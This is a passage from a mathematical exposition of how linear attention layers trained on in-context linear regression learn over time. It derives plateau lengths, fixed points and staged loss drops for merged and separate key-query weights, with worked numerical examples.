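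The law is exact for gradient flow from any starting point, but the heads become parallel only if the constants are small compared with the final weights.

### The solution for white inputs

When Λ = I, the feature z is white up to a constant factor, E(zzᵀ) = κI with κ = 1 + (1 + D)/N. Every U_i then keeps the direction of the identity matrix while it grows. One number describes the whole model, the total value strength S = Σ_i v_i². It obeys

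τ dS/dt = 2S(√D − κS),

which is the sigmoid equation of a single mode in a linear network. If the two layers start aligned and of equal size w_init, Zhang and colleagues obtain the prediction σ(t)βᵀx_q with

σ(t) = e^(2√D t/τ) / [κ(e^(2√D t/τ) − 1) + √D/w_init²].

The loss is D(1 − 2σ + κσ²).

For D = 4 and N = 31, κ is 36/31, or about 1.16. The multiplier σ rises from almost zero to 31/36, or 0.86, and the loss falls from 4 to 20/36, or 0.56. The table gives the values for w_init = 0.01.

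| Time | σ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | 4.00 |
| 1.0τ | 0.003 | 3.98 |
| 1.5τ | 0.02 | 3.84 |
| 2.0τ | 0.13 | 3.06 |
| 2.5τ | 0.48 | 1.22 |
| 3.0τ | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 3.5τ | 0.85 | 0.56 |

No closed solution is available for a general covariance, but the length of the plateau follows from the early growth. While M is small, G stays close to Λ², so the earlier waiting time for a product of two factors applies, with ‖Λ²‖ as the signal strength:

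t_plateau ≈ τ ln(1/w_init)/‖Λ²‖.

In the example, ‖Λ²‖ = 2, so the estimate is 2.3τ. The exact solution has completed about 60 per cent of its fall by then, so the estimate marks the middle of the drop rather than its start. The fall is 10 per cent complete at 1.7τ and 90 per cent complete at 2.6τ.

Random initial weights make the plateau slightly longer. Zhang and colleagues draw the weights so that each layer has an overall size of about w_init, but most of the first layer points in directions that do not grow. According to the early-growth equations, the growing part starts at about half of w_init when D = 4, which delays the drop by another 0.3τ.

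The plateau's length depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues because ‖Λ²‖ involves fourth powers. Four inputs with variance 0.25 each give a norm of 0.125 and a plateau of 37τ for w_init = 0.01. With eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but the plateau shortens to 24τ.

### What the trained model computes

At the global minimum, w₂ᵀW₁ = E(y_q zᵀ)E(zzᵀ)⁻¹. This is the ordinary least-squares formula for predicting y_q from z across all training prompts. Zhang and colleagues show that the same function is also an approximate regression within each prompt:

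ŷ_q = βᵀ(Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N)⁻¹x_q.

As N grows, this tends to βᵀΛ⁻¹x_q. The extra term for finite N shrinks the prediction, which limits the error on prompts whose sample covariance is unusually large. For Λ = I, the remaining loss is D(D + 1)/(N + D + 1). With D = 4, increasing the number of examples from 31 to 310 would reduce it from 0.56 to 0.06.

For a single head, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* had already found minima of this kind, where the value weight times the key-query matrix is the inverse of a matrix that tends to Λ. Its convergence proof required a long argument specific to attention. Zhang and colleagues point out that, because of the equivalence, existing convergence proofs for linear networks apply to any number of heads.

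The result also extends to prompts of varying length, as when a model must predict every y in a sequence from the pairs before it. The formulas depend on the length N only through the average of 1/N. For lengths spread evenly from 1 to 31, this average is 0.13, so the trained model is the same as for a fixed length of about eight. In simulations where the model predicted every y, the loss for merged attention still had a single drop.

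### With a fixed value weight, the plateau disappears

A model with one head, v = 1 throughout and only U trained can represent the same functions as the merged model. Its prediction βᵀUx_q is linear in the trained weights, so its loss is a convex quadratic function with no saddle. Gradient flow becomes

τ dU/dt = Λ² − E(Λ̂²)UΛ.

At U = 0 the right-hand side is Λ², so learning begins immediately. Starting from zero, U keeps the eigenvectors of Λ. If u_d is its eigenvalue along e_d, then for long prompts

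τ du_d/dt = λ_d²(1 − λ_d u_d),  u_d(t) = (1 − e^(−λ_d³t/τ))/λ_d.

The shortfall in each direction decays exponentially at the rate λ_d³/τ, independently of the other directions. The loss is the sum of the terms λ_d e^(−2λ_d³t/τ), and it has neither a plateau nor a sudden drop.

Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derived this equation as the one-layer case of a theory of deep linear attention. They applied gradient descent directly to the single matrix that combines the value, key and query weights because its loss landscape is simple. When the eigenvalues of Λ follow a power law, the loss in their model falls as a power of the training time, as the model learns directions with smaller and smaller eigenvalues.

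The plateau is also absent with short prompts and limited data. Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, set the value matrix to the identity and trained the merged matrix on a finite number of prompts. The training equation is again linear, and they solved it exactly, with one exponential for each eigenvector of the Hessian. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, averaging over all possible prompts would make all the rates equal, but the Hessian of a finite sample has a spread of eigenvalues, so the rates differ. If there are fewer prompts than trained weights, some eigenvalues are zero, and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) the weights never move in those directions.

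The plateau in merged attention therefore comes from training the value weight together with the key-query matrix, because when both are near zero, each grows at a rate proportional to the other.

### A slow tail when the eigenvalues differ

For unequal eigenvalues, Zhang and colleagues report that the weights change direction during training. On the plateau, each U_i aligns with Λ², which strongly favours the leading eigenvectors. By the end of training, it must align with the final solution, which is close to Λ⁻¹ and favours the weakest eigenvectors. The comparison with the fixed-value model shows how long this rotation can take. The argument below is derived from the training equations and is not a theorem in their paper.

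With parallel heads and total value strength S, the matrix M obeys

τ dM/dt = S·G + (⟨M, G⟩/S)M.

The first term is the equation of the fixed-value model, sped up by the factor S. The second stretches M as a whole. After the model has fitted the leading directions during the drop, it still has to learn almost all of the contribution from any eigenvector e_d with a small λ_d. That eigenvector's part of G is λ_d²(1 − λ_d m_d), where m_d is the eigenvalue of M along e_d, so m_d starts to rise at a speed of about Sλ_d²/τ. This speed is low but not zero, so the model is not near a saddle. Close to the minimum, the shortfall in the weakest direction decays at a rate between Sλ_D³/τ and 2Sλ_D³/τ.

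This example uses the thin cloud of inputs from earlier, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1, and long prompts. The plateau estimate for w_init = 0.01 is 5.7τ. The last column of the table comes from integrating the equations numerically, starting from aligned weights of this size. The middle column comes from the formula for the fixed-value model, starting at U = 0.

| Time | Loss, value weight fixed at 1 | Loss, value weight trained |
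|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2τ | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 8τ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100τ | 0.08 | 0.075 |
| 200τ | 0.07 | 0.024 |
| 300τ | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The merged model's loss falls by nine tenths in one drop, and the rest takes hundreds of τ to disappear. The model still finishes well before the fixed-value model, because S grows from about 1 after the drop to about 10 at the end. On a graph of only the first 20τ, the tail would look like a second plateau, but its length does not depend on the initial scale. Smaller initial weights delay the drop, but the weak direction is still half learned about 190τ after it.

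A single drop accurately describes the loss curve when the eigenvalues are similar or when the weak directions account for little of the loss. If the weak directions account for much of the loss, a merged model may still be far from its final solution just after the drop.

### Several drops with vector outputs

Merged weights do not always lead to a single drop. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, studied one merged head whose output y is a vector with as many entries as x. The hidden rule is a matrix W with y = Wx, and a trained matrix P replaces the single number v on the value side of the head. For long prompts, the prediction is close to PWΛ̂Ux_q.

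They assume that P, U and every rule W have the same eigenvectors as the input covariance. Each eigenvector then has its own pair of trained numbers, p_d in P and u_d in U. Training follows

τ dp_d/dt = λ_d² u_d(1 − κ_d p_d u_d),  τ du_d/dt = λ_d² p_d(1 − κ_d p_d u_d),

with κ_d = λ_d + (λ_d + tr(Λ))/N. If the two numbers start equal, their product follows a sigmoid and approaches 1/κ_d. Starting from a small value ε, it takes a time of about

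τ ln(1/(κ_d ε))/(2λ_d²).

Learning speed is therefore proportional to the squared eigenvalue. Clearly separated eigenvalues give separate sigmoids, so the loss has several plateaus and drops. In simulations, the growth of four modes and the loss curve closely matched the formulas.

This differs from the slow tail of the single-output model, as an example with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.1 shows. For long prompts and ε = 0.0001, the strong mode appears after 5.8τ and the weak one after about 580τ. Reducing ε to 10⁻⁸ moves the weak mode to about 1,040τ, so the delay does come from time spent near a saddle. In the single-output model, all eigenvectors share the same value weight. Once the strong direction has made that weight large, the model can learn the weak direction without a separate wait for exponential growth.

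The staged result depends on stronger assumptions than the single-drop result. If all the matrices have the same eigenvectors, the task splits into separate one-dimensional regressions, each with its own two-factor product. The model does not need to learn the eigenvectors, much as in the earlier proof for diagonal attention weights. Mainali and Teixeira also treat the sample covariance of each prompt as if it had the same eigenvectors as Λ, which is a good approximation only for long prompts. In shorter prompts, sampling noise mixes the directions, and the equations for the modes no longer separate exactly.

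Mainali and Teixeira then looked for similar stages in ordinary attention-only transformers with one to four layers. They tracked the effective rank of the weight matrices, which is higher when the singular values are closer to equal. In the models with two or more layers, the effective rank dipped around the time in-context learning emerged, most clearly in the key-query matrices. The one-layer model, which did not acquire the ability, had no such dip. The pattern is consistent with some directions growing before others but, like the stable-rank measurements of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, it is only weak evidence for saddles.

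## Separate weights: the fixed points and what each one computes (2025)

Mainali and Teixeira obtained several drops from merged weights by giving the model vector outputs and assuming that all the matrices share their eigenvectors. Neither condition is needed when the key and query weights are separate. Zhang and colleagues found that the single-output model then has fixed points between the zero function and the final solution, one for each set of eigenvectors of Λ that it could have learned. The heads in this section have rank one, and each has a value weight v_i, a key vector k_i and a query vector q_i.

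### The training equations

The prediction is βᵀMx_q with M = Σ_i v_i k_i q_iᵀ. Gradient flow moves the three factors of each head according to

τ dv_i/dt = k_iᵀGq_i,  τ dk_i/dt = v_i Gq_i,  τ dq_i/dt = v_i Gᵀk_i,

where G is the same error matrix as in the merged model:

G = Λ² − E(Λ̂²)MΛ.

The first term is the whole signal in the data, as before. The second is the part the model already fits. It is the average of ββᵀMx_q x_qᵀ, where ββᵀ = Λ̂wwᵀΛ̂ averages to E(Λ̂²) and x_q x_qᵀ averages to Λ.

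All heads share G, so they affect one another only through the sum M. In the merged model, the key-query matrix obeys τ dU_i/dt = v_i G, so every entry of G acts on it directly. In the separate model, G enters the key vector's update only through Gq_i and the query vector's only through Gᵀk_i, so an error in a given direction has no effect on a head whose key and query vectors have no component in that direction.

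Zhang and colleagues also describe the model as a sum of linear networks. Their input is again the cubic feature z, which consists of D blocks, each equal to β times one entry of x_q. The first layer of a head takes the dot product of each block with the same vector k_i, as a convolution applies one filter at many positions. The second layer sums the D results, weighted by the entries of q_i, and the third multiplies the sum by v_i. In the earlier example, with β = (1, −0.5) and x_q = (1.1, 0.9), the key vector (1, 0) turns the four entries of z into (1.1, 0.9), and the query vector (1, 0) selects 1.1. The merged model is a two-layer network on the same input, with no shared weights in its first layer.

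### Why every set of eigenvectors gives a fixed point

The matrix E(Λ̂²) has the same eigenvectors as Λ, so the error splits into separate directions. Its eigenvalue along e_d is

a_d = λ_d² + (λ_d² + λ_d tr(Λ))/N.

Now choose any set S of eigenvectors for the model to have learned, and suppose that the heads add up to

M_S = the sum of (λ_d/a_d) e_d e_dᵀ over the eigenvectors in S.

Along an eigenvector in S, the error is λ_d² − a_d·(λ_d/a_d)·λ_d = 0. Along any other eigenvector, M_S contributes nothing and the error keeps its initial value λ_d². The error matrix is therefore

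G = the sum of λ_d² e_d e_dᵀ over the eigenvectors outside S.

If a head has a nonzero value weight and its key and query are both combinations of eigenvectors in S, then Gq_i = 0 and Gᵀk_i = 0, because the eigenvectors are orthogonal. All three gradients are therefore zero. If a head's weights are all zero, its gradients are also zero, because each contains a product of two zero weights. No weight changes in either case, even though G is not zero.

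For eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and prompts of 31 examples, a₁ is 0.178. If the model has learned only e₁, one head has v k qᵀ = 2.25 e₁e₁ᵀ and the other heads are zero. The remaining errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 along e₂, e₃ and e₄. These errors don't affect the active head because both of its vectors lie along e₁.

Zhang and colleagues state three conditions on the weights:

- The products v_i k_i q_iᵀ of all the heads add up to M_S.
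- In every head with a nonzero value weight, the key and the query are both combinations of eigenvectors in S.
- In every head with a zero value weight, the key or the query (or both) is such a combination.

The last condition is stricter than necessary. If v_i is zero, the only other requirement is that k_iᵀGq_i = 0. This also holds in cases the condition excludes, such as when the model has learned only e₁ and an idle head has k = e₂ and q = e₃. A head with v_i = 0 contributes nothing to the prediction, so these extra settings add no new functions.

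The simplest way to meet the conditions is to use one head for each learned eigenvector, with k = q = v e_d and v = (λ_d/a_d)^(1/3). Zhang and colleagues prove that this arrangement has the smallest sum of squared weights of any that produces M_S. In the example, the four value weights would be 1.31, 1.43, 1.61 and 1.95, with larger weights for weaker directions.

Heads can also satisfy the conditions without each aligning with an eigenvector. Suppose the model has learned e₁ and e₂, and M_S has the entries M₁ and M₂ along them. Two heads with v = 1 can produce these entries together if the first has k = e₁ + e₂ and q = (M₁e₁ + M₂e₂)/2, and the second has k = e₁ − e₂ and q = (M₁e₁ − M₂e₂)/2. The mixed terms cancel in the sum, so the model computes the same function as with aligned heads, and both heads are at rest.

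Each of the D eigenvectors is either in S or not, which gives 2^D functions. With D = 4 there are 16: the zero function, four with one learned direction, six with two, four with three, and the final solution with all four. With D = 10 there are 1,024. A model needs at least D heads to have fixed points for all 2^D functions.

### Why there are no others

Zhang and colleagues prove that these are fixed points, but not that they are the only ones. If the eigenvalues are all different, the training equations imply that there are no others, by the following argument.

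At any fixed point, a head with a nonzero value weight has Gq_i = 0 and Gᵀk_i = 0. Adding up over the heads gives GMᵀ = 0 and GᵀM = 0. Inserting the formula for G turns these into

ΛM = MᵀE(Λ̂²)M and E(Λ̂²)⁻¹Λ²Mᵀ = MΛMᵀ.

Both right-hand sides are symmetric matrices, so the left-hand sides must be symmetric too. Let M_cd be the entry of M that links the eigenvectors e_c and e_d, and let ρ_d = λ_d²/a_d. The two symmetries then require

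λ_c M_cd = λ_d M_dc and ρ_d M_cd = ρ_c M_dc.

For c ≠ d, both matrix equations can hold with nonzero entries only if λ_cρ_c = λ_dρ_d. But ρ_d increases with λ_d, so different eigenvalues give different products and the off-diagonal entries must be zero. For the diagonal entries, the first matrix equation becomes λ_d M_dd = a_d M_dd², whose only solutions are M_dd = 0 and M_dd = λ_d/a_d. At a fixed point, each direction is therefore either absent or fully learned, as in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

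Suppose that, in the example with very long prompts, the only active head points between two eigenvectors, with its key and query along u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v k qᵀ = 2.86 uuᵀ. Then Gq = 0, so the value and key weights are not changing. But Gᵀk is a positive multiple of e₁ − e₂, which turns the query towards e₁, so the head is not at a fixed point.

If two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique. The model can then learn any direction in the plane they span, so the fixed points form a continuous family instead of a finite set.

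The matrix M_S is the final solution multiplied by a projection onto the learned eigenvectors. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) shows that every critical point of an ordinary linear network of a fixed rank is likewise the optimal map times a projection. It also constructs paths along which the loss falls from these points to the best map of a given rank.

In separate attention, it is easy to find a way down whenever one head is still idle with zero weights. Giving it the value weight ε and the key and query εe_d, for a direction e_d that the model has not learned, changes the loss by

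−2λ_d²ε³ + λ_d a_d ε⁶.

This is negative for small positive ε and positive for small negative ε, so the point is a saddle. The loss is very flat around it. At the saddle where the model has learned only e₁, moving an idle head to ε = 0.1 along e₂ lowers the loss by less than 0.0002.

### The regression at each point

Training from small weights tends to pass near the points where the model has learned the m leading eigenvectors. There the prediction is

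ŷ_q = the sum over d = 1, …, m of (ρ_d/λ_d)(e_dᵀβ)(e_dᵀx_q).

As the prompt gets longer, β approaches Λw, so e_dᵀβ approaches λ_d wᵀe_d, and ρ_d approaches one. The prediction becomes the sum of (wᵀe_d)(e_dᵀx_q) over the first m eigenvectors, which is principal component regression with m components. The other fixed points compute the same kind of regression on other sets of eigenvectors, such as the second and fourth.

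For a finite prompt, the model only approximates this regression. With one component, ordinary regression on the prompt's examples estimates the rule's coefficient along e₁ by dividing e₁ᵀβ by e₁ᵀΛ̂e₁, the variance of those examples along e₁. The model has to use the same divisor for every prompt. In the example, the divisor is λ₁/ρ₁ = 0.445, somewhat above the true variance of 0.4.

The factor ρ_d therefore shrinks the estimate. Written out, it is

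ρ_d = 1/(1 + (1 + tr(Λ)/λ_d)/N).

The shrinkage follows from a small regression across prompts, in which the model estimates the coefficient wᵀe_d from e_dᵀβ. The average product of the two is λ_d, and the average square of e_dᵀβ is a_d, so the multiple of e_dᵀβ with the smallest average squared error is λ_d/a_d, or ρ_d/λ_d. If e_dᵀβ always equaled λ_d wᵀe_d, a_d would be λ_d² and there would be no shrinkage.

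Two kinds of sampling noise make a_d larger than λ_d². The variance of the examples along e_d differs from prompt to prompt, which adds 2λ_d²/N. The inputs along e_d also correlate by chance with those along the other eigenvectors, so the rest of the rule contributes to e_dᵀβ, which adds λ_d(tr(Λ) − λ_d)/N. In the example, the first term is 2/31 of λ_d² in every direction, while the second is 1.5/31 of λ_d² for e₁ and 9/31 for e₄. The model's weight is therefore 90 per cent of its long-prompt value along the strongest direction, e₁, but only 74 per cent along the weakest, e₄.

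Learning another direction does not change the factors of the directions already learned. The outputs y_n in the prompt depend on the whole rule, whatever the model has learned, so the leakage stays the same.

Suppose, for example, that the rule has coefficient 1 along every eigenvector and the query has components 0.6, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3 along them, so the right answer is their sum, 1.0. With very long prompts, the model predicts 0, 0.6, 1.1, 0.7 and 1.0 at the fixed points where it has learned zero to four directions. With prompts of 31 examples, its average predictions are 0, 0.54, 0.98, 0.64 and 0.86. Learning the third direction makes the answer worse at both prompt lengths, because the missing third and fourth contributions had nearly cancelled. The loss averaged over all rules and queries still falls with each added direction.

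### The height of each plateau

The loss at a fixed point is the sum over eigenvectors e_d of λ_d times the mean squared error of the model's estimate of wᵀe_d. The cross terms average to zero because the query's components along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated.

For a direction outside S, the estimate is zero. The coefficient has variance one, so the contribution is λ_d. For a direction in S, the mean squared error is

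1 − 2(λ_d/a_d)λ_d + (λ_d/a_d)²a_d = 1 − ρ_d.

Adding up gives the loss

L(S) = tr(Λ) − the sum of λ_dρ_d over the eigenvectors in S.

Learning e_d thus lowers the loss by λ_dρ_d, regardless of which other directions the model has learned. The table gives the values for the eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Directions learned | Eigenvalue added | ρ of the added direction, N = 31 | Loss, N = 31 | Loss, very long prompts |
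|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| e₁ | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| e₁, e₂ | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.3 |
| e₁, e₂, e₃ | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| all four | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0 |

For very long prompts, the loss is the sum of the eigenvalues the model has not yet learned. With 31 examples, every plateau after the first is higher than this sum, and the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.14 because each learned direction adds a remainder of λ_d(1 − ρ_d) to the loss. The task has no noise, so ordinary least squares could recover all four coefficients exactly from 31 examples. The attention layer cannot do this because it would have to invert each prompt's own covariance.

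Zhang and colleagues trained four heads on this task from six random starting points, and the loss plateaus matched the predicted values for N = 31. When the model has to predict every y in a sequence, the average of 1/N, which is 0.13, replaces 1/31, as it did for merged weights. The predicted plateaus are then 1.00, 0.73, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.38, and the simulated curves again matched the theory well.

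The height of a plateau does not always show which function the model has learned. With 31 examples, a model that had learned e₂ and e₄ would have a loss of 0.66, close to the 0.64 for e₁ alone. The loss for e₁, e₃ and e₄ is 0.40, compared with 0.38 for e₁ and e₂. For very long prompts, the two losses in each pair are equal. The weights do distinguish these cases. In the simulations, the key vectors that had grown pointed along the leading eigenvectors.

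### What the merged model lacks

Merged attention has only the first and last of these fixed points, even though both models can express the same functions when there are at least D heads. In the example, the losses at these two points are 1.00 and 0.14.

A merged head can be set to compute any of the 14 functions in between, but training then moves it away from that function. If a single merged head has v = 1 and U = 2.25 e₁e₁ᵀ, it makes the same predictions as the separate model that has learned only e₁. The error matrix is also the same, with 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01 along the other eigenvectors. In the merged head, these errors act on U directly, so its entry along e₂ starts to grow at the rate 0.09/τ. This cannot happen in the separate model, because an idle head's weights can move only if at least two of its three factors are nonzero.

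## Separate weights: the order and timing of the drops (2025)

For D = 4, the separate model has 16 fixed points, but training from small weights passes near only five. The first is the zero function, and at the others the model has learned e₁, then e₁ and e₂, then the first three eigenvectors, and finally all four. In general, Zhang and colleagues find that training passes near D + 1 of the 2^D points. The order comes from how a head's key and query vectors grow while they are still close to zero. The timing comes from a single equation for the head's value weight, but it holds only if the weights take a particular form.

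### Growth near zero

While all the weights are small, the model's prediction is negligible and the error matrix G is almost equal to Λ². For each head, the training equations become

τ dv/dt = kᵀΛ²q,  τ dk/dt = vΛ²q,  τ dq/dt = vΛ²k.

These equations omit the fifth-order terms in the weights, which are tiny compared with the remaining second-order terms. Each head's equations contain no other head's weights, so at this stage the heads grow independently.

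The matrix Λ² multiplies the component along each eigenvector e_d by λ_d², so the directions also separate. Adding the equations for k and q shows that the sum of their components along e_d grows at the rate λ_d²v/τ. Its size at time t is therefore its starting size multiplied by

e^(λ_d²V(t)), where V(t) = (1/τ) ∫₀ᵗ v(t′) dt′.

V is the accumulated value weight of the head. The difference between the two components shrinks by the same factor, so the key and query become nearly equal as they grow. If v is negative, the sum shrinks and the difference grows, so the key and query end up pointing in opposite directions. The minus signs cancel in the product v k qᵀ, so it grows along e_d e_dᵀ whether v is positive or negative.

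All directions within a head share the same V, so only λ_d² distinguishes them. The component along e₁ has the largest exponent, so it grows fastest.

Zhang and colleagues extend this argument to the later plateaus by induction. Once the model has learned the first m eigenvectors, G contains only the terms λ_d²e_d e_dᵀ with d greater than m. In a head that is still small, the components along the learned eigenvectors stop changing, and the component along e_{m+1} grows fastest. The next head to grow therefore turns towards the unlearned eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

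### How well a head aligns

In the head that learns e₁, the e₁ component grows fastest, but the e₂ component grows too. The exponential solution also gives the amount of e₂ that remains in that head. The estimate below follows from that solution, but Zhang and colleagues do not state it.

The component along e₂, relative to the component along e₁, changes by the factor e^((λ₂² − λ₁²)V). Once the head points mostly along e₁ and its three factors have similar sizes, v grows in proportion to the leading component, so v/v(0) is about e^(λ₁²V). Eliminating V gives the leftover factor

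(v/v(0))^(λ₂²/λ₁² − 1).

For eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.3, the exponent is 0.09/0.16 − 1, or about −0.44. If the head grows a hundredfold, the factor is 0.13, so a head that starts with equal components along the two eigenvectors still has about an eighth as much of e₂ as of e₁. Thousandfold growth reduces the factor to 0.05, and reaching 0.01 would take about 37,000-fold growth.

Alignment is easier when the ratio of the larger eigenvalue to the smaller is higher. After hundredfold growth, the factor is 0.08 for eigenvalues 0.3 and 0.2, and 0.03 for 0.2 and 0.1. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, a later and more general theory, Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove a result with the same kind of exponent for two-layer linear networks, with the singular values of the data in place of λ₁² and λ₂².

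### Why the leftover fades

An eighth is a sizeable error, and a head that kept it would not match the fixed points exactly. But the leftover does not last, as a second short derivation from the full training equations shows. Take a head that has learned e₁, with all other heads near zero, and let κ and χ be the small components of its key and query along e₂. To first order they obey

τ dκ/dt = v(λ₂²χ − (a₂λ₁²/a₁)κ),  τ dχ/dt = v(λ₂²κ − λ₁λ₂χ),

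where a₁ and a₂ are the eigenvalues of E(Λ̂²), as before. Both components decay to zero if λ₁³/a₁ is larger than λ₂³/a₂. These two quantities are the amounts by which learning e₁ or e₂ lowers the loss, so the condition always holds when λ₁ is the larger eigenvalue. For eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and prompts of 31 examples, the slowest part of the leftover shrinks by a factor of e every 51τ. From small initial weights, the next plateau lasts for hundreds of τ, which is long enough to remove it.

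Exchanging the two eigenvectors gives a fixed point that is out of order, where a head has learned e₂ while e₁ is still missing. Any small component of that head along e₁ would grow, in this example by a factor of e every 31τ. If the component started at one per cent of the head's size, the head would turn away from e₂ within about 140τ. An idle head that starts at v = 0.01 needs several hundred τ to grow noticeably.

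For D = 4, the same instability exists at each of the 11 out-of-order points, at least when each learned eigenvector has its own head, because each point lacks an eigenvector stronger than one the model has learned. Training might come close to such a point by chance, but an active head would soon turn towards the stronger eigenvector. At the five points in eigenvalue order, no active head can lower the loss by turning towards a missing eigenvector, so any further drop in the loss requires an idle head to grow.

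### The assumed form of the weights

To predict the timing, Zhang and colleagues assume that, from the start of one plateau to the end of the following drop, the weights have a simple form. Theorists call such an assumption an ansatz. For the plateau on which the model has already learned m eigenvectors, it consists of three parts:

- Heads 1 to m have finished growing. Head d has k = q = v e_d, with v fixed at the value (λ_d/a_d)^(1/3).
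- Head m + 1 has k = q = v(t)e_{m+1}, and only its size v(t) changes.
- All other heads are zero.

The numbering of the heads is arbitrary, and which head grows first depends on the random start.

The form requires the value weight, key and query of a head to have equal size. The reason is a conservation law. According to the training equations, v², kᵀk and qᵀq all change at the same rate, 2v kᵀGq/τ, so

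kᵀk − qᵀq = constant and kᵀk − v² = constant.

Zhang and colleagues show that the law holds for any loss function, because the three rates of change contain the same derivative of the loss. The law keeps the differences between the squares of the sizes constant, so the sizes become nearly equal only as the head grows. If a head starts with v = 0.01 and a key of length 0.02, the squares differ by 0.0003 throughout training. When v reaches 0.1, the length of the key is 0.1015, and at v's final value of about 1.3, the two differ by about 0.01 per cent. The assumption of equal sizes can therefore be quite wrong for an individual head at the beginning of training.

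Weights that have exactly this form keep it under gradient flow. The first m heads do not move, because G has no component along their eigenvectors, and heads with zero weights stay at zero. For the growing head, G multiplies e_{m+1} by λ² − λav³, where λ = λ_{m+1} and a = a_{m+1}. The updates of the key and query then stay along e_{m+1}, and all three equations reduce to the same one:

τ dv/dt = λ²v² − λav⁵.

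For each drop, a single equation thus replaces a system of H(2D + 1) equations, one for each trained parameter. With four heads and D = 4, that system has 36 equations.

Random initial weights do not have this form. The linearised equations explain why they should approach it, but the account of the full sequence of drops relies on assuming the form and on simulations. No theorem covers the whole path from small random weights to the final solution. In their general theory, Zhang and colleagues prove that a carefully chosen small push away from one saddle can lead to a fixed point with one more active head. They also argue that ordinary training stays close to such paths, but describe these arguments as heuristic.

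A proof would have to track the idle heads, because components that grew in them on earlier plateaus are still present at each new saddle. In the diagonal linear networks of Pesme and Flammarion, such components can change the order of learning.

Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the form to compare two optimisers in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*. They claim less for it than Zhang and colleagues do, saying only that it describes the early growth of each direction. They add that the behaviour in their own simulations was similar throughout training.

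### The length of each plateau

The scalar equation has two terms. When v is small, the first dominates and v accelerates as it grows. Growth stops when the two terms balance, at v³ = λ/a, or

v_final = (λ/a)^(1/3).

This is the value weight of a head at the fixed point where the model has learned that head's eigenvector, so the assumed path ends at the correct point.

While v is small, τ dv/dt = λ²v², which is the earlier equation for a product of three factors, with λ² as the strength of the signal. The length of the plateau is therefore

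t_plateau ≈ τ/(λ²v),

where v is the value weight of the next head at the start of that plateau.

Integrating the full equation gives the time as a function of v. Zhang and colleagues note that this result cannot be inverted to give a general formula for v in terms of t, but it can still be used to time the drop. The head's contribution to the prediction is proportional to v³, and when it has reached a fraction f of its final value, the loss has completed 1 − (1 − f)² of its fall. The drop is therefore 10 per cent complete when v is at 37 per cent of its final value, and 90 per cent complete when v is at 88 per cent.

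The table applies these formulas to prompts of 31 examples, assuming the next head has v = 0.01 at the start of every plateau.

| Eigenvalue | Plateau before the drop | Length relative to the first | Time from 10 to 90 per cent of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 625τ | 1 | 10τ |
| 0.3 | 1,111τ | 1.8 | 16τ |
| 0.2 | 2,500τ | 4 | 32τ |
| 0.1 | 10,000τ | 16 | 107τ |

Each drop takes less than two per cent of the time the model spends on the plateau before it, so the loss curve looks like a staircase. The first drop is half complete at 619τ, which is within about one per cent of the time the plateau formula predicts. The merged model's plateau for the same covariance and w_init = 0.01 lasts only about 24τ.

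The relative lengths, 1 to 1.8 to 4 to 16, are the ratios of 1/λ². Gangavarapu and colleagues make the same comparison by integrating from a common starting value ε, but they stop when v reaches a fixed fraction of its final size. For long prompts, the stopping point is v = cλ^(−1/3) with a constant c, and the time is

(τ/λ²)(1/ε − λ^(1/3)/c).

When ε is small, the first fraction dominates and the ratios are almost the same. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the time for the eigenvalue 0.1 is 16.5 times the time for 0.4.

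### Why real timings differ

The ratios depend on the next head being equally small at the start of every plateau. This is unrealistic because the heads that will be learned later are also growing, though more slowly.

The effect is easy to calculate if each eigenvector has its own head, already aligned with it at the start of training. These heads do not affect one another, so each one's drop comes τ/(λ²v(0)) after training starts. If they all begin at v = 0.01, the drops come at about 625τ, 1,111τ, 2,500τ and 10,000τ. The plateaus before these drops last 625τ, 486τ, 1,389τ and 7,500τ, in the ratio 1 to 0.8 to 2.2 to 12. The second plateau is shorter than the first, even though its eigenvalue is smaller, because the second head's v has grown from 0.01 to 0.023 by the first drop.

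Zhang and colleagues initialize the heads randomly in their simulations. The value weights have variance w_init²/H, and the entries of the rank-one keys and queries have variance w_init²/(HD). A head's value weight and key therefore have the same typical size, but its key and query point in random directions. The head's early growth depends on kᵀΛ²q, which is a sum of terms with random signs and is usually smaller than the λ₁²v² of an aligned head.

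If v and kᵀΛ²q have opposite signs, as they do in half of all heads on average, the value weight shrinks at first, and the head begins to grow only after one of the two has changed sign. A head with a fairly large initial v may therefore take longer to grow than one with a smaller v and matching signs.

Differences in the starting value shift the later drops more. For aligned heads, raising v(0) by 10 per cent brings the drop for the eigenvalue 0.4 forward by 57τ and the drop for 0.1 forward by about 900τ. Zhang and colleagues give a related reason for the spread they observed between runs. The length of a later plateau depends on the next head's value weight when that plateau begins, which depends on the random start and the training since then. The theory supplies this weight only for the first plateau, so the formula cannot predict the length of later plateaus from the initial scale alone.

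Separate drops can also occur when eigenvalues are repeated. Zhang and colleagues saw plateaus in this case, where only the random initialization can separate the heads.

### Comparison with simulation

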